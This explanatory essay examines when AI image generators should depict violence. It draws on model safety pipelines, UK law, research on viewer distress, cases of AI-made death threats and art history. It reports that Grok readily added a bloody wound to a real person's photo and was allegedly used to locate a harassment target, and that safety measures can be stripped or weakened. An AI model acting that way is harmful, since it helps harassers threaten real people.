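# Should image generators ever depict violence, and in what contexts?

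## Image generators, violent images and six test requests

An image generator is an AI system that makes or edits pictures from a written request, sometimes starting from a picture the user uploads. OpenAI's image models were producing more than 3 billion pictures a week by September 2026, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). Users ask for battle scenes, wounds, executions, horror posters and faked news pictures, and developers have to decide which of these requests to fulfil.

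Image generators should depict violence in some contexts and not in others, because the same wound can appear in a surgical manual, on a war memorial and in a threat. In 1924 the German pacifist Ernst Friedrich published a book of more than 180 photographs from German military and medical archives, as Rok Antyfaszystowski's *War Against War* describes. Campany (2009) notes in *War and the Medical Gaze* that the book included medical pictures of terrible facial injuries, along with images that censors had suppressed or that nobody had meant for the public. Friedrich left the photographs unchanged but added ironic captions in four languages, which turned clinical and military records into an argument against war. Apel recounts in *Cultural Battlegrounds* that when he put pictures from the book in his shop window, Berlin police confiscated them at bayonet point.

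### How a request becomes a picture

Image generators learn from captioned pictures. DALL·E 2, released in 2022, learned from hundreds of millions of them, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*. It is a diffusion model, a common design. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture in steps until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to reverse the process. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and gradually refines it into an image, as Chalkdust's *What a load of noise* explains. The words of the request guide this refinement. The system works in many small steps because they are easier than going from noise to a clean image all at once, according to Yan's *Text-to-Image*.

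The same request gives a different picture when the starting noise is different (McCormick, 2022). This matters for anyone writing rules, since a request for a battlefield could give distant smoke on the first try and a severed arm on the second.

Some generators are instead autoregressive, meaning they build a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from those before it, much as a chatbot produces text. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes one that is part of the chat model itself. It could also transform a user's photograph, so a violent picture could be made from a photo of a real person.

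The image model may also receive words the user didn't write. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* explains that the language model GPT-4 expanded vague requests into more detailed ones before the image was generated. A user who typed only "a medieval siege" might get casualties they never mentioned.

### Three points where a rule can act

A developer can apply a rule to the training data, the request or the finished picture. This choice considerably affects how much the rule can take into account.

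DALL·E 2 is an early example of a rule on training data. OpenAI used classifiers, which are programs that sort requests or pictures into allowed and disallowed, to remove graphic violence and sexual content before training. It set them to remove too much rather than too little, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed roughly 5% of the dataset, although most of those pictures broke no rule. They also skewed what remained. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" only 6% less, an imbalance that OpenAI mostly corrected by giving some pictures more weight. The filters looked only at the pictures and not at the captions, so they could not distinguish a surgeon's teaching photograph from a killer's trophy.

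Filtering the training data also fails to prevent many unsafe images. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on sets of pictures with different shares of unsafe images, then gave each version 10,000 prompts, nine in ten of which were meant to draw out unsafe pictures. When 9.6% of the training images were unsafe, so were 26.4% of the results. When they removed every training image that their classifier called unsafe, the figure was still 16.6%. On harmless prompts, it stayed at about 1% whatever the training data. "Unsafe" here covers nine categories, including nudity and weapons, so these are not rates of violence. But the likely explanation, that the model can compose unsafe scenes from individually safe pictures, applies to violence too. For example, a model that has learned what knives, skin and red liquid look like may be able to depict a stabbing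 without having seen one in training.

The other two points apply when somebody asks for a picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes checks on the text and any uploaded picture, including a combined analysis of the two to catch malicious edits, and then a check on the finished picture before the user sees it. The request is the first point where purpose can be considered, but only as the user describes it, and anyone can type "for medical training". The check on the finished picture can catch content introduced by the random noise or the rewriting. Neither check covers what happens to the picture after the user saves it.

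Both checks also depend on the developer running the system. Users can remove them from a model that anyone can download, so Friedrich and colleagues consider measures taken during training more durable. But those measures can weaken somewhat too. When the researchers trained their cleanest model further on a small set of entirely safe pictures, its unsafe output rose by 8.7 percentage points.

### Model policy, platform policy and law

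Three kinds of rules apply to a generated picture. A model policy is a developer's written rules on what its system may produce. A platform policy is a social network's rules on what users may post. The law binds both companies and users, and varies by country. A picture can comply with some of these rules and break others. For example, a horror film poster might comply with the model policy and the law but break the platform policy of the network where its maker wants to advertise the film.

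Part 3 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 lists kinds of content that are harmful to children, including depictions of serious violence. The duties apply to services that carry users' posts or return search results, so they cover a picture when somebody posts it or it appears in search results. *Guidance on content harmful to children*, from the British communications regulator Ofcom, treats real and synthetic pictures alike.

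One difference between generating a picture and hosting one is what the decision-maker knows. A host can see the finished picture, usually with a caption, an account history and other users' reactions. On bullying, Ofcom expects services to use whatever information is reasonably available, including complaints. A generator's developer may have only a one-line prompt, and has to make the first decision before the picture exists.

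Mistakes also have different consequences for hosts and developers. A host that removes a photograph may remove the public's only view of an event. A developer that refuses a request destroys no record, but someone may go without a picture they needed and no camera had taken. If a host wrongly allows a picture, it can later blur it, hide it from children or take it down. A developer cannot recall a picture that a user has saved, and that picture would not exist without the developer's system. Developers, unlike hosts, can supply a milder picture instead. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that the company trained one mode of an earlier generator to turn adversarial requests into safe ones.

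### Violent, graphic, photorealistic, and in what context

A violent image shows physical harm to people or animals, or the result of such harm. This includes both a cartoon punch and a mass grave, so calling an image violent does little to settle whether a generator should make it.

A picture is more graphic the more detail it shows of an injury, with gore at the extreme. It is gratuitous when it is more graphic than its purpose requires. The Online Safety Act covers any depiction of "real or realistic serious violence" against a person, bloody or not, but it covers a depiction of serious injury only where the injury appears "in graphic detail".

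A photorealistic picture is one that a viewer could mistake for a photograph, whether or not it is graphic. An engraving of a beheading can be very graphic without being photorealistic, while a photorealistic picture of a street with covered bodies on the pavement shows no injuries. Ofcom uses "realistic" more broadly to mean accurate or true to life, which includes detailed video game characters that few people would mistake for photographs.

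A photographic look matters in violent images because it suggests that the victim is real. In *Memory as a Freeze-Frame*, Sontag (2004) compares a 1588 etching by Hendrick Goltzius, in which a dragon chews off a man's face, with a close-up photograph of a First World War veteran with a ruined face. The etching displays the artist's skill, while the photograph records what happened to a real person, so looking at it brings shame as well as shock. Sontag suggests that perhaps only people who could relieve such suffering or learn from it, such as military surgeons, have a right to look. Image generators complicate this comparison because they can produce a realistic close-up of a wounded veteran who never existed. Looking at an invented man wrongs nobody, but a viewer who takes the picture for a photograph has no way of knowing that he is invented.

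Context means the facts outside a picture that change its effect: who asks for it, why, for whom, and with what caption or label. It can reverse a picture's meaning. Sontag recounts in *Regarding the Pain of Others* that at the start of the Balkan wars of the 1990s, Serb and Croat propagandists passed around the same photographs of children killed in the shelling of a village, changing only the caption. Ofcom's examples also depend on context. Depictions of graphic war injuries without adequate explanation count as harmful to children, but depictions of people suffering serious injuries in a war zone do not when they are part of a journalistic article.

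### Six test requests

The following requests differ in the ways that these definitions pick out.

- **A.** A user asks for a photorealistic picture, in the style of a news photograph, of dead bodies in a street of a named city that is at war now. The request gives no purpose.
- **B.** A teacher asks for a drawing of a historical massacre that nobody photographed. It is for a school history lesson.
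- **C.** A user asks for a realistic picture of a gunshot wound to the thigh, with the torn tissue visible. The user's stated purpose is to train medical staff in trauma care.
- **D.** A user asks for a poster for a horror film. It should show the mutilated body of a fictional victim.
- **E.** A user names a real mass murderer and asks for a poster that presents the killer as a hero. No victim or injury needs to appear in it.
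- **F.** A user uploads a photograph of a private person, gives the person's name, and asks for an edit that shows them bruised and bleeding from a beating. The request does not mention the person's consent.

Requests A and B both concern the killing of real people, and they test the distinction between documentation and depiction. Documentation is the use of a picture as a record that a particular event took place. Request A is for an image that looks like such a record, although no camera was there. Depiction is showing an act or event, which by itself neither approves nor condemns it. Request B is for a depiction that no pupil will mistake for a photograph.

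C tests the line between graphic and gratuitous. The detail is extreme, and whether the purpose requires it depends on a statement that the generator cannot verify. D tests the same line when the purpose is to frighten, which makes it much harder to say how much gore would be too much. It also tests whether a fictional victim makes a difference. Under the Online Safety Act's provision on realistic violence it does not, because "person" there is not limited to a real person.

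Request E raises the distinction between depicting violence and glorifying it, which means presenting violence or those who commit it as admirable or worth imitating. A portrait with no victim or injury is not a violent image by the definition above, but Ofcom includes a post depicting a murderer as saint-like among its examples of content that promotes violence.

Request F tests the difference between an invented victim and a real, identifiable person who never agreed to appear. The injuries might be no worse than those in a photograph of a boxing match, but the person depicted is most at risk, whoever else sees the image. Ofcom lists derogatory manipulated pictures of an individual as an example of bullying.

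## Who a violent picture can harm, and how strong the evidence is

A violent picture can distress the people who look at it, and perhaps make them more aggressive or less compassionate. It can harm the person it shows and that person's family, even if few others see it. It can also frighten someone who receives it as a threat. The evidence on these harms is uneven. Psychologists have surveyed and tested many thousands of viewers and still disagree about lasting effects, whereas much of what is known about AI-made threats comes from news reports of individual cases.

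### Distress after real attacks

Much of the research on viewers followed terrorist attacks and mass shootings. Holman, Garfin and Silver (2014), in *Media's role in broadcasting acute stress following the Boston Marathon bombings*, surveyed 4,675 American adults two to four weeks after the April 2013 attack. Respondents reported how many hours a day they had spent on coverage in the week after the bombing, and how often they had experienced each of 30 symptoms of acute stress, such as feeling on edge. The average acute stress score was 43. People who reported six or more hours a day scored about 16 points higher than those who reported less than an hour and a half. Being at or near the bombing, or close to someone who was, added only about 6 points.

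Only about 4.5% of the sample had high acute stress by psychiatric criteria, but the odds were more than nine times as high among the heaviest followers of the news as among the lightest. That estimate is imprecise, since anything from about 4 to 24 times would fit the data. Holman and colleagues propose that repeated coverage prolongs fear by keeping people thinking about an event after the danger has passed.

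This survey cannot show that the coverage caused the stress, because it asked about both at the same time and frightened people may watch more news. Holman and colleagues think it most plausible that each increases the other. The survey company had asked most of these people about anxiety, depression and television habits before the bombing, and adjusting for their answers barely changed the result, so those factors are less likely to explain the link. The measure of coverage is also crude. It adds up hours of television, radio, print, online news and social media, so an hour of watching television coverage while following it on a phone counts as two, and it includes radio, which has no pictures.

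Thompson, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Media exposure to mass violence events can fuel a cycle of distress*, followed the same panel for three years, ending after a gunman killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in June 2016. They analysed the 4,165 people who answered at least two of four surveys. Those who had followed more coverage of the Boston bombing had more post-traumatic symptoms six months later, with a correlation of 0.33 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). People with more symptoms worried more about future events two years after the bombing (0.44). Those who worried more then followed more coverage of the Orlando shooting (0.23) and had more acute stress after it (0.48).

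Here the Boston coverage at least came before the symptoms, which makes a causal reading more credible. But an anxious disposition could still explain each of these associations. The researchers adjusted for earlier diagnoses and earlier experience of violence, which capture disposition only roughly. They also measured Orlando coverage and Orlando stress in the same survey.

Neither study separates pictures from the rest of the news. A later analysis of the Boston data, *It matters what you see* (Holman, Garfin and Silver, 2024), comes closer. The more often people had seen bloody images of the bombing, the more post-traumatic symptoms, fear of terrorism and trouble with daily functioning they had six months later, even after allowing for their hours of coverage. This is the most direct evidence that graphic content matters in its own right, though it is a correlation. There is some evidence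 that the tone of coverage matters too. *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content* found that participants startled less easily in periods with more coverage of the marathon, much of it positive in tone. They also reported somewhat less distress, but that result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing several outcomes.

Experiments can establish cause, at least for reactions that last a few minutes. In *A nervous wait*, Takarangi, Bridgland and Simister (2023) showed 220 people 60 pictures for five seconds each in a mock Instagram feed. Twenty of the pictures were unpleasant. Anxiety rose sharply, to an average between "somewhat" and "moderately" anxious. In a companion experiment, plain grey panels replaced the unpleasant pictures for one group, whose anxiety did not change. These experiments show that unpleasant pictures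 upset people in the short term, but they did not measure how participants felt a month later.

### Whether the findings apply to generated pictures

None of these studies used generated pictures. In their 2024 review, Holman and colleagues list as an open question whether people respond to AI-made violence as they do to real violence. Researchers have begun to study viewers of current wars, but this work also concerns media coverage. *Media Exposure and Vicarious Trauma*, for example, adapts a questionnaire on trauma from media exposure for young adults in Italy.

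The closest evidence in the review is a 2012 experiment by Kobach and Weaver. They showed gory photographs to two groups, telling one that the pictures were real and the other that they were fake, with false Hollywood copyright notices added to the "fake" ones. People who believed the pictures were fake judged them less negatively overall, but the difference came mostly from the men, and women rated both versions as equally negative. The participants were college students, and rating how unpleasant a picture is doesn't measure how much it upsets the person rating it. Still, the result suggests that believing a picture is fake makes some difference, and that an "AI-generated" label would comfort some viewers more than others.

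This matters when applying the Boston findings to the test requests. The user who orders the horror poster in request D knows that the victim is invented, has asked for the gore, and will probably look at it for a few minutes. The Boston respondents spent hours a day following coverage of a real attack that they feared might happen again. Their experience is more relevant to request A, the realistic picture of bodies in a named city at war, which could reach people who take it for a photograph, some of whom may have family there. Relihan and colleagues, whose work the 2024 review describes, surveyed Americans five days after the Orlando shooting, which took place on Latin Night at a gay club. Hispanic and LGBTQ+ respondents reported more acute stress than others, partly because they had followed more of the coverage.

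### Violent games and aggression

An older worry is that violent entertainment makes people violent, and much of the argument has been about video games. Games are a useful comparison because their violence is invented, as it is in requests C and D. *Habitual violent media exposure does not bias facial emotional processing* describes the usual theory that violent media strengthen hostile patterns of thought, making a person quicker to read an ambiguous act, such as a shove in a corridor, as an attack.

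The two sides of this dispute have found nearly the same correlation between playing violent games and later aggression. Prescott and colleagues pooled longitudinal studies, in which researchers question the same young people at least twice, and found a correlation of 0.078. Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*, pooled 28 samples with about 21,000 young people and found 0.059. Squaring 0.059 suggests that, roughly, violent games would account for a third of one per cent of the differences in aggression between young people.

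Prescott and colleagues concluded that the relationship is real and meaningful. Drummond and colleagues had decided in advance to treat anything below 0.10 as too small to matter in practice, so they concluded the opposite. That threshold is a judgement, and one reviewer of their paper wanted it as low as 0.04 while another wanted it as high as 0.2.

The better sceptical argument is about study quality. Drummond and colleagues scored each study on good practices, such as using a standard measure of aggression, having someone other than the player rate the game's violence, and registering the analysis plan beforehand. In the studies with more of these safeguards, the correlation was 0.012, indistinguishable from zero. Studies that followed young people for longer also found slightly smaller effects, whereas a harm that accumulates should produce larger effects over time. Papers that cited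 no evidence against their own hypothesis reported much larger effects (0.114) than papers that cited some (0.032).

On the other side, Anderson and colleagues combined longitudinal studies with experiments and one-off surveys, and concluded that violent games are a causal risk factor for aggression, according to the summary in *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects*. That paper adds that when an effect is small, some studies will miss it, so a few null results don't refute it. This is fair, but it doesn't explain why the more careful studies should be the ones that miss the effect.

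Participants' beliefs about a study's purpose can affect how aggressive they appear. In *The Game Within the Game*, Seetahul and Greitemeyer (2024) ran two experiments, with 788 and 1,182 people. They told some participants that the researchers wanted to confirm that violent games increase aggression, and others that the researchers wanted to show no effect. Violent gaming was associated with higher aggression only in the group told that the researchers wanted to show no effect. Regular players apparently presented themselves as gentler when they thought the researchers wanted to blame their hobby. This bias could hide a real effect, whereas critics of the research usually worry about bias that creates a false one.

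Researchers were still arguing about violent video games in 2026, when Teng and Bushman reanalysed a 2024 study by Lacko and colleagues. *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research* replied to their reanalysis. One point of dispute was whether to score players by the most violent of up to three games they named. The original study had not recorded how long players spent on each game, so every scoring method had drawbacks.

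Even the higher estimate only weakly supports refusing violent pictures because they might make users aggressive. A game player commits the violence, often for hours, and the game may reward it, while the user of an image generator looks at a still picture. A picture that celebrates an attacker could still inspire an attack, but that danger depends on the praise and could arise even if the picture showed no blood.

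### Numbness and compassion

In *On Photography* (1977), Susan Sontag argued that pictures of suffering lose their force with repetition. She described her shock at first seeing photographs from Nazi camps when she was twelve, and claimed that after decades of such pictures, the photography of suffering had done at least as much to deaden conscience as to stir it. In *Regarding the Pain of Others* (2003), she was no longer sure, and asked what evidence there was that atrocity photographs lose their effect. She now put more blame on television, where viewers who tire of one image can switch to another, and on helplessness, because she thought compassion withers when people can't act on it. She also gave up her earlier hope that society might limit its supply of images, because she thought no committee would ever ration them.

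The developer of an image generator can limit the horrific images its own product makes, so it matters which of Sontag's two views is right. Laboratory evidence doesn't settle the question. *Kill the Enemy*, an overview of research on violent games, describes some studies in which players had weaker bodily reactions to violent images after playing, and others that found no difference between violent and non-violent versions of the same game. A 2010 meta-analysis linked violent games to lower empathy and weaker emotional responses. A later brain-imaging study of men who did not normally play such games found no loss of empathy.

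The surveys after Boston and Orlando fit Sontag's later doubts somewhat better. Thompson and colleagues found that people who had reacted strongly to the first attack reacted more strongly to the second, the opposite of numbness. But these surveys measured fear and stress, and someone can become more afraid for themselves while caring less about strangers.

The response to one photograph from 2015 gives a more direct measure of compassion. It showed the body of Alan Kurdi, a small Syrian boy, lying face down on a Turkish beach on 2 September, and newspapers around the world put it on their front pages. By then the war in Syria had killed an estimated 250,000 people. The Swedish Red Cross had been collecting money for Syrian refugees for almost a month, so researchers can compare donations before and after the photograph appeared.

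| Period | Average donated per day (Swedish kronor) |
|---|---|
| Week before the photograph | 34,284 |
| First week after | 1,908,437 |
| Second week after | 404,626 |
| Sixth week after | 57,990 |

Daily giving rose 55-fold and then fell by almost four-fifths within a week. By the sixth week it was no longer significantly higher than before the photograph. But the number of people signing up to give every month also rose, from 106 in August to 1,061 in September, and almost none of them had cancelled by January. Sontag thought compassion needed to be put into action, and signing up gave people a way to do that.

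These figures cover one fund in one country, and the picture appeared alongside many news reports that would have raised some money without it. They are still hard to reconcile with the idea that people had become numb to images of suffering. The picture also contains no blood, so the figures don't support showing gore. In their 2024 review, Holman and colleagues do cite an experiment in which Grizzard and colleagues showed participants scenes from a mass execution of Iraqis by the Islamic State group. The reviewers write that the anger and disgust such images provoke can increase moral sensitivity and the desire for governments to act, but they found no rigorous evidence that graphic pictures lead people to help.

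The number of victims in a picture may matter more than how badly hurt they look. In one experiment on charity appeals, people felt less good about giving when the appeal showed two needy children instead of one. This suggests that a drawing of one family could move pupils more than a field of corpses in request B, the drawing of a massacre for a history lesson, and would be easier for them to look at.

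The photograph of Alan Kurdi moved people because they believed a particular boy had drowned. A photorealistic picture of an invented child might raise money too, but only by deceiving donors about what had happened. A picture of a real massacre that is presented as a drawing would not deceive them in this way.

### Warnings and blurred pictures

A company that worries about distress can show a warning instead of refusing. Instagram, for example, blurs some pictures behind a short warning and lets the user decide whether to look. Holman and colleagues recommended warnings of some kind in their 2014 study, but later experiments have given that advice little support.

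Blurring a picture does not stop most people from looking at it. Bridgland, Bellet and Takarangi (2022), in *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat*, found that 80 to 85% of participants either said they would uncover a blurred picture or did so when they had the chance. People with more severe symptoms of conditions such as depression were no more likely to leave the blur in place. The pattern seems to hold outside the laboratory. Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) describes a diary study of 261 people aged 17 to 25, in which nearly 90% of those who came across a trigger warning chose to view the content, mostly out of curiosity.

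Warnings also don't make the pictures less upsetting. In one of the experiments by Takarangi and colleagues, half the participants saw a blurred screen with a warning before each unpleasant picture, and the other half saw no warning. Anxiety rose by about the same amount in both groups. In another, 99 people saw only the warning screens, and their anxiety still rose by 0.39 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023) pooled the research on warnings of this kind in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*. They likewise found that warnings made people more uneasy beforehand and had no effect on how they felt about the material itself.

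Blurring can be useful even if 80 to 85% of people uncover a picture. On a large platform, the remaining 15 to 20% are a lot of people who avoid something they didn't want to see. The others have at least chosen to look. People interviewed for *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* valued blurring for this reason, although they were talking about pictures of self-harm.

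The wording on the screen also matters. Simister (2024), in *Beyond the blur*, found that participants uncovered pictures least often when the screen briefly described them, and that the description did not make participants more anxious. "A soldier with a severe leg wound" is therefore a better warning than "sensitive content", which leaves people wondering what is underneath. Advice on coping, such as thinking about something else or seeing the picture in a different light, reduced distress afterwards.

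An image generator needs warnings less than a social network does, because users usually know what to expect from a picture they requested. If the picture is more graphic than the user asked for, such as a medieval siege with severed limbs, the generator could blur it and describe it, or make a less graphic version.

### People who are shown or threatened

A violent picture harms people differently when it shows the person who receives it rather than someone else. The Star's *AI is making death threats way more realistic* (2025), a syndicated New York Times report, describes the harassment of Caitlin Roper, who works for the Australian activist group Collective Shout. While she was campaigning against video games that glorify rape and sexual torture, harassers sent her hundreds of posts, including AI-made pictures and videos of her violent death. Some of the videos showed her in a blue floral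 dress that she owns and had worn in a newspaper photograph a few years earlier. She said that such details made the threats feel more real.

The dress frightened Roper because it showed that somebody had studied her. Unlike a viewer of war footage, who can remember that the danger is far away, the target of a threat is meant to believe it is close. Some of the harassers also claimed to have used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to find out where Roper and her colleagues lived and which cafes they went to.

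X, the social network where most of the abuse appeared, took down some of the pictures but repeatedly told Roper that others showing her violent death did not break its rules. She eventually posted some examples herself to document the threats, and X temporarily locked her account for gratuitous gore while some of the threats stayed up.

Making such a picture used to take skill or a large collection of photographs of the target. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the New York Times that a single profile picture is now enough. When the paper's reporters tested Grok in 2025, it readily added a bloody gunshot wound to a photograph of a real person, which is almost the same as request F. The reporters also found a YouTube channel with more than 40 realistic videos, most of them probably AI-made, each showing a woman being shot. YouTube closed the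 channel after they asked about it.

A violent picture can be a threat without being realistic, though realism makes the threat worse. In 2023 a man sent the Florida judge Jennifer Johnson a video in which an attacker hacks and shoots a figure that looks and walks like her. He probably made it with a character tool from the video game Grand Theft Auto 5, according to The Star. *'Not a way to live'* (Norwood, 2025) reports that the video terrified her children. A court convicted the man after a trial in November 2024 and gave him the maximum sentence of 15 years, according to WLRN (2025), a Florida public broadcaster. Every American state has some law against written or electronic threats to kill. But the courts have been inconsistent about AI-generated content, WLRN adds, because it can be hard to decide who is liable and to prove what they intended.

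A violent picture can threaten people it doesn't show. In spring 2025, a fake video of a student carrying a gun put a high school into lockdown. The video frightened the whole school and made the student look like a would-be killer.

Pictures of the dead can hurt people without threatening anyone. In 2023 TikTok users posted AI-made clips in which likenesses of murdered children described their own deaths. One of the children was James Bulger, a two-year-old whom two older boys killed in Merseyside in 1993, and his mother publicly condemned the clips. Dead children cannot consent to such clips or be hurt by them, but their families can be hurt, and nobody asked them for permission. This objection is weaker when the victims are unnamed or died long ago. A drawing of unnamed victims of a massacre several centuries ago would not hurt any living parent, but request B would need more care if the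 massacre took place within living memory and the teacher wanted recognisable faces.

These cases can't show how common such pictures are, and reporters naturally look for the worst examples. But they leave much less doubt about cause than the surveys of viewers do. Researchers can't easily tell whether news coverage made an anxious person more anxious, but when a woman is frightened by videos that depict her own murder, the cause is clear without a control group.

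### Request F: a real person, beaten

Request F is for an edit that makes a named private person look beaten. The easiest way to find out what is wrong with it is to change one part at a time.

If the injuries stay the same but the face is invented, there is no real person to humiliate or frighten. It is an ordinary picture of injuries that a make-up artist or a crime novelist might want. It might upset some viewers, but there is little evidence that it would do them lasting harm.

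Suppose the user instead asks for a picture of the same real, named person lying motionless on a kitchen floor, with no blood or visible wound. This picture is less graphic than the beating, yet it could frighten its target just as much, especially if the kitchen looks like their own. Making a picture less graphic is often a good answer to a violent request, but here the result would still be a threat. A blurred screen would not help either, since the sender wants the person most at risk to look at the picture.

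Consent changes the case much more. An actor might want to see how bruises will look on their own face before a role. A survivor of domestic abuse might let a campaign use their face. Either picture could be identical to the one in request F without wronging the person in it. But someone who agrees to appear beaten on a film poster hasn't agreed to let a stranger send the picture to their parents. The generator can't tell whether a user who types "this is me" is telling the truth. A developer could ask for a live selfie that matches the uploaded photograph, which would stop many people from passing off a colleague's picture as their own.

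The full name in request F is a weak clue about whom the picture is for. The edit requires only the photograph, so adding the name suggests that the user cares about this particular victim. But people also name a friend when they want a birthday card that shows the friend losing a boxing match, and most requests like F may well be jokes of this kind.

Even so, refusing to make a joke birthday card does far less harm than giving a harasser a picture that threatens someone who had no say in the matter. The generator should therefore refuse request F as written, even without proof that the user means harm. It could offer to put the same injuries on an invented face, which would serve a make-up artist or a novelist but be of little use for threatening anyone.

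## Depicting violence without endorsing it: the disputes over art

Few people would deny that depicting an act is different from approving of it. A painter who puts a crucifixion above an altar, for example, isn't approving of crucifixion. The disputes are about particular pictures, because viewers who agree on what a picture shows may disagree about the attitude it conveys or whether the artist should have made it.

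### How Goya's prints convey an attitude

Between 1810 and 1820 the Spanish court painter Francisco Goya made 82 prints about the war against Napoleon's army and the years after it. The series, now known as *The Disasters of War*, includes executions, famine and rape, and nobody published it until 1863, 35 years after Goya's death. *Worldlessness and the Worst in Goya’s Disasters of War* describes plate 39, in which three mutilated corpses hang in a tree like trophies. Goya's sarcastic title, "Great deeds! With the dead!", makes it hard to take the print as a celebration, though the men who hung the corpses there might have enjoyed a picture of their work.

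Some critics compare Goya's *Disasters of War* prints to war photographs. *Goya on Sexual Violence* (Iarocci, 2022) argues that this comparison misses much of their meaning, which comes from the captions and the order of the prints. In print 9, a woman fights off a soldier who is trying to rape her, while an older woman is about to stab him in the back. The caption is "They do not want to". In print 10, soldiers have overpowered their victims, and the caption is "Neither do they". Someone who saw only the first print might conclude that women who resist hard enough will escape. The second print contradicts that, because these women resist too. This is a problem for any rule that judges pictures one at a time, because neither print makes the point alone.

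Goya also directs sympathy within each picture. In plate 10, Iarocci notes, one attacker's arm is enormous compared with the other limbs, and the victim's white dress stands out against the dark figures around her. In plate 26, "One cannot look", bayonets enter from the edge of the picture and the soldiers holding them are out of sight, so only the victims have faces. If an artist drew the same execution from behind the soldiers, with gleaming uniforms and small, faceless victims, the picture would show less suffering and much more admiration for the killers. Viewpoint, faces, composition and title are therefore better signs of approval than the amount of blood.

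### Otto Dix and the Nazis

The German artist Otto Dix volunteered for the First World War and served as a machine gunner. In 1924 he published *Der Krieg* ("The War"), a portfolio of fifty etchings of corpses, shell-shocked soldiers and ruined landscapes. The Museum of Modern Art's *Otto Dix. The War (Der Krieg)* says the portfolio "neither glorifies" the war nor makes heroes of its soldiers. Dix let acid eat into the printing plates repeatedly to imitate decaying flesh. His titles gave exact places and dates, which made the etchings seem like records of particular events, although he worked from memory, photographs and studies of bodies in catacombs.

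Dix had mixed feelings about war. Fitzke, in *Otto Dix draws in the trench*, quotes him calling war terrible "but nevertheless something powerful", and MoMA describes his enthusiasm for it while he was sketching at the front. So an artist partly attracted to war can still make pictures that show little to admire in it.

Viewers disagreed about Otto Dix's painting *The Trench* (1923). The canvas, more than two metres high and wide, showed a trench after days of shelling, with torn bodies, maggots, a corpse impaled on stakes and an undamaged wristwatch. *Die Verfolgung des Gemäldes Schützengraben (1923) von Otto Dix* (Schubert, 2000) recounts that a Cologne museum exhibited it in December 1923 and that visitors queued to see it. It hung behind a grey curtain, an early version of the blurred screen. Museums still warn visitors about Dix's work. *Otto Dix*, the Minneapolis Institute of Art's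 page for its 2024–25 showing of *Der Krieg*, carries a content advisory.

The critic Alfred Salmony thought Otto Dix's *The Trench* had no message and simply showed what war was like. Walter Schmits called it a painted pacifist sermon. He complained that a heap of mutilated corpses shows as little of soldiers' heroism as drowned bodies on a beach show of sailors' courage. Julius Meier-Graefe had no objection to gore in art. He said that one of Rembrandt's anatomy paintings, with its open belly, was good enough to kiss, but Dix's picture made him want to vomit. Willi Wolfradt replied that this was the right reaction, and that it would be much worse if rotting corpses made gentlemen's mouths water. He wanted the picture hung in schools.

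The museum returned the painting to Dix's dealer in January 1925. In 1927 the critic Ernst Kállai wrote that it could serve a fanatical worshipper of war just as well as a pacifist. Schubert rejects this because the Nazis saw the painting as an attack on the German people's will to fight. Their hostility doesn't prove that nobody could admire war through it, but if the painting suited both sides equally well, the Nazis should have found some use for it other than ridicule.

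The Nazis dismissed Dix from his professorship in Dresden in April 1933 and showed *The Trench* that autumn in an exhibition of "degenerate" art. One of his former students was reportedly held for some hours for defending it there. The catalogue of the larger 1937 exhibition called it "painted military sabotage". Holocaust Encyclopedia's *Otto Dix* lists the *Der Krieg* etchings among the works that Nazi students burned in 1933, and says that *The Trench* was probably burned too. Schubert, however, traces the painting to a dealer who bought it from the Nazis for $200 in January 1940. Nobody knows what happened to it after that.

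Richard Müller, the Nazi-era head of the Dresden academy, wrote in 1933 that fallen soldiers deserved a monument that honoured them, and that Dix's horrible display of misery degraded them. Developers should notice that Müller could have used a humane-sounding rule, one that allows violent pictures only if they treat the dead respectfully, to ban *The Trench*.

### The covered "Guernica"

Picasso painted *Guernica* in 1937, after German and Italian aircraft bombed the Basque town of that name. It shows a woman screaming over her dead child, a dying horse and a fallen soldier, but no aircraft or attackers. A tapestry copy has hung at the entrance to the United Nations Security Council since 1985, apart from a break that ended in February 2022, according to the United Nations' *Guernica (Tapestry after 'Guernica' by Pablo Picasso)*.

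On 5 February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction and that war might be needed to disarm it. Diplomats often spoke to the press in front of a tapestry of Picasso's *Guernica* at the UN. The Taipei Times' *UN practices its own kind of cover-up* (2003) reported that the UN hid the tapestry behind a blue cloth and a row of flags.

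UN officials denied that covering the *Guernica* reproduction was symbolic. They said they wanted a clear background for the cameras, and that television reporters had complained that the wild lines and screaming figures made a bad backdrop for interviews. The Los Angeles Times' *No place for art in debate?* calls this account "wobbly". Det danske Fredsakademi's *Guernica Reproduction Covered at UN* (2003) reports a different reason from an unnamed diplomat, who said it would be inappropriate for Powell or the American ambassador to talk about war surrounded by women, children and animals crying out in horror. Dowd's New York Times column *Powell Without Picasso* (2003) also reported diplomats' worry about a "mixed message".

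The timing doesn't show which explanation is true. ArtsJournal's *Censorship Or Convenience?* summarises a report that the UN may have acted because the tapestry had appeared on television worldwide behind the weapons inspector Hans Blix on 27 January. Det danske Fredsakademi dates the curtain to the same day, which is possible if it went up after Blix had spoken. That sequence would fit both a political motive and a complaint from camera crews who had just filmed Blix.

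According to the diplomats, the problem was that the tapestry conveyed its attitude to war too clearly. The Museo Reina Sofía's *El tapiz de Guernica oculto con una cortina azul en la ONU* notes that Powell's claims later proved false, which makes the decision to cover the tapestry look worse than it could have at the time. Covering it also failed to avoid attention. Quiroga-Villamarín (2025), in *The Many Lives of Guernica*, suggests that international lawyers' most vivid image of *Guernica* may be its absence.

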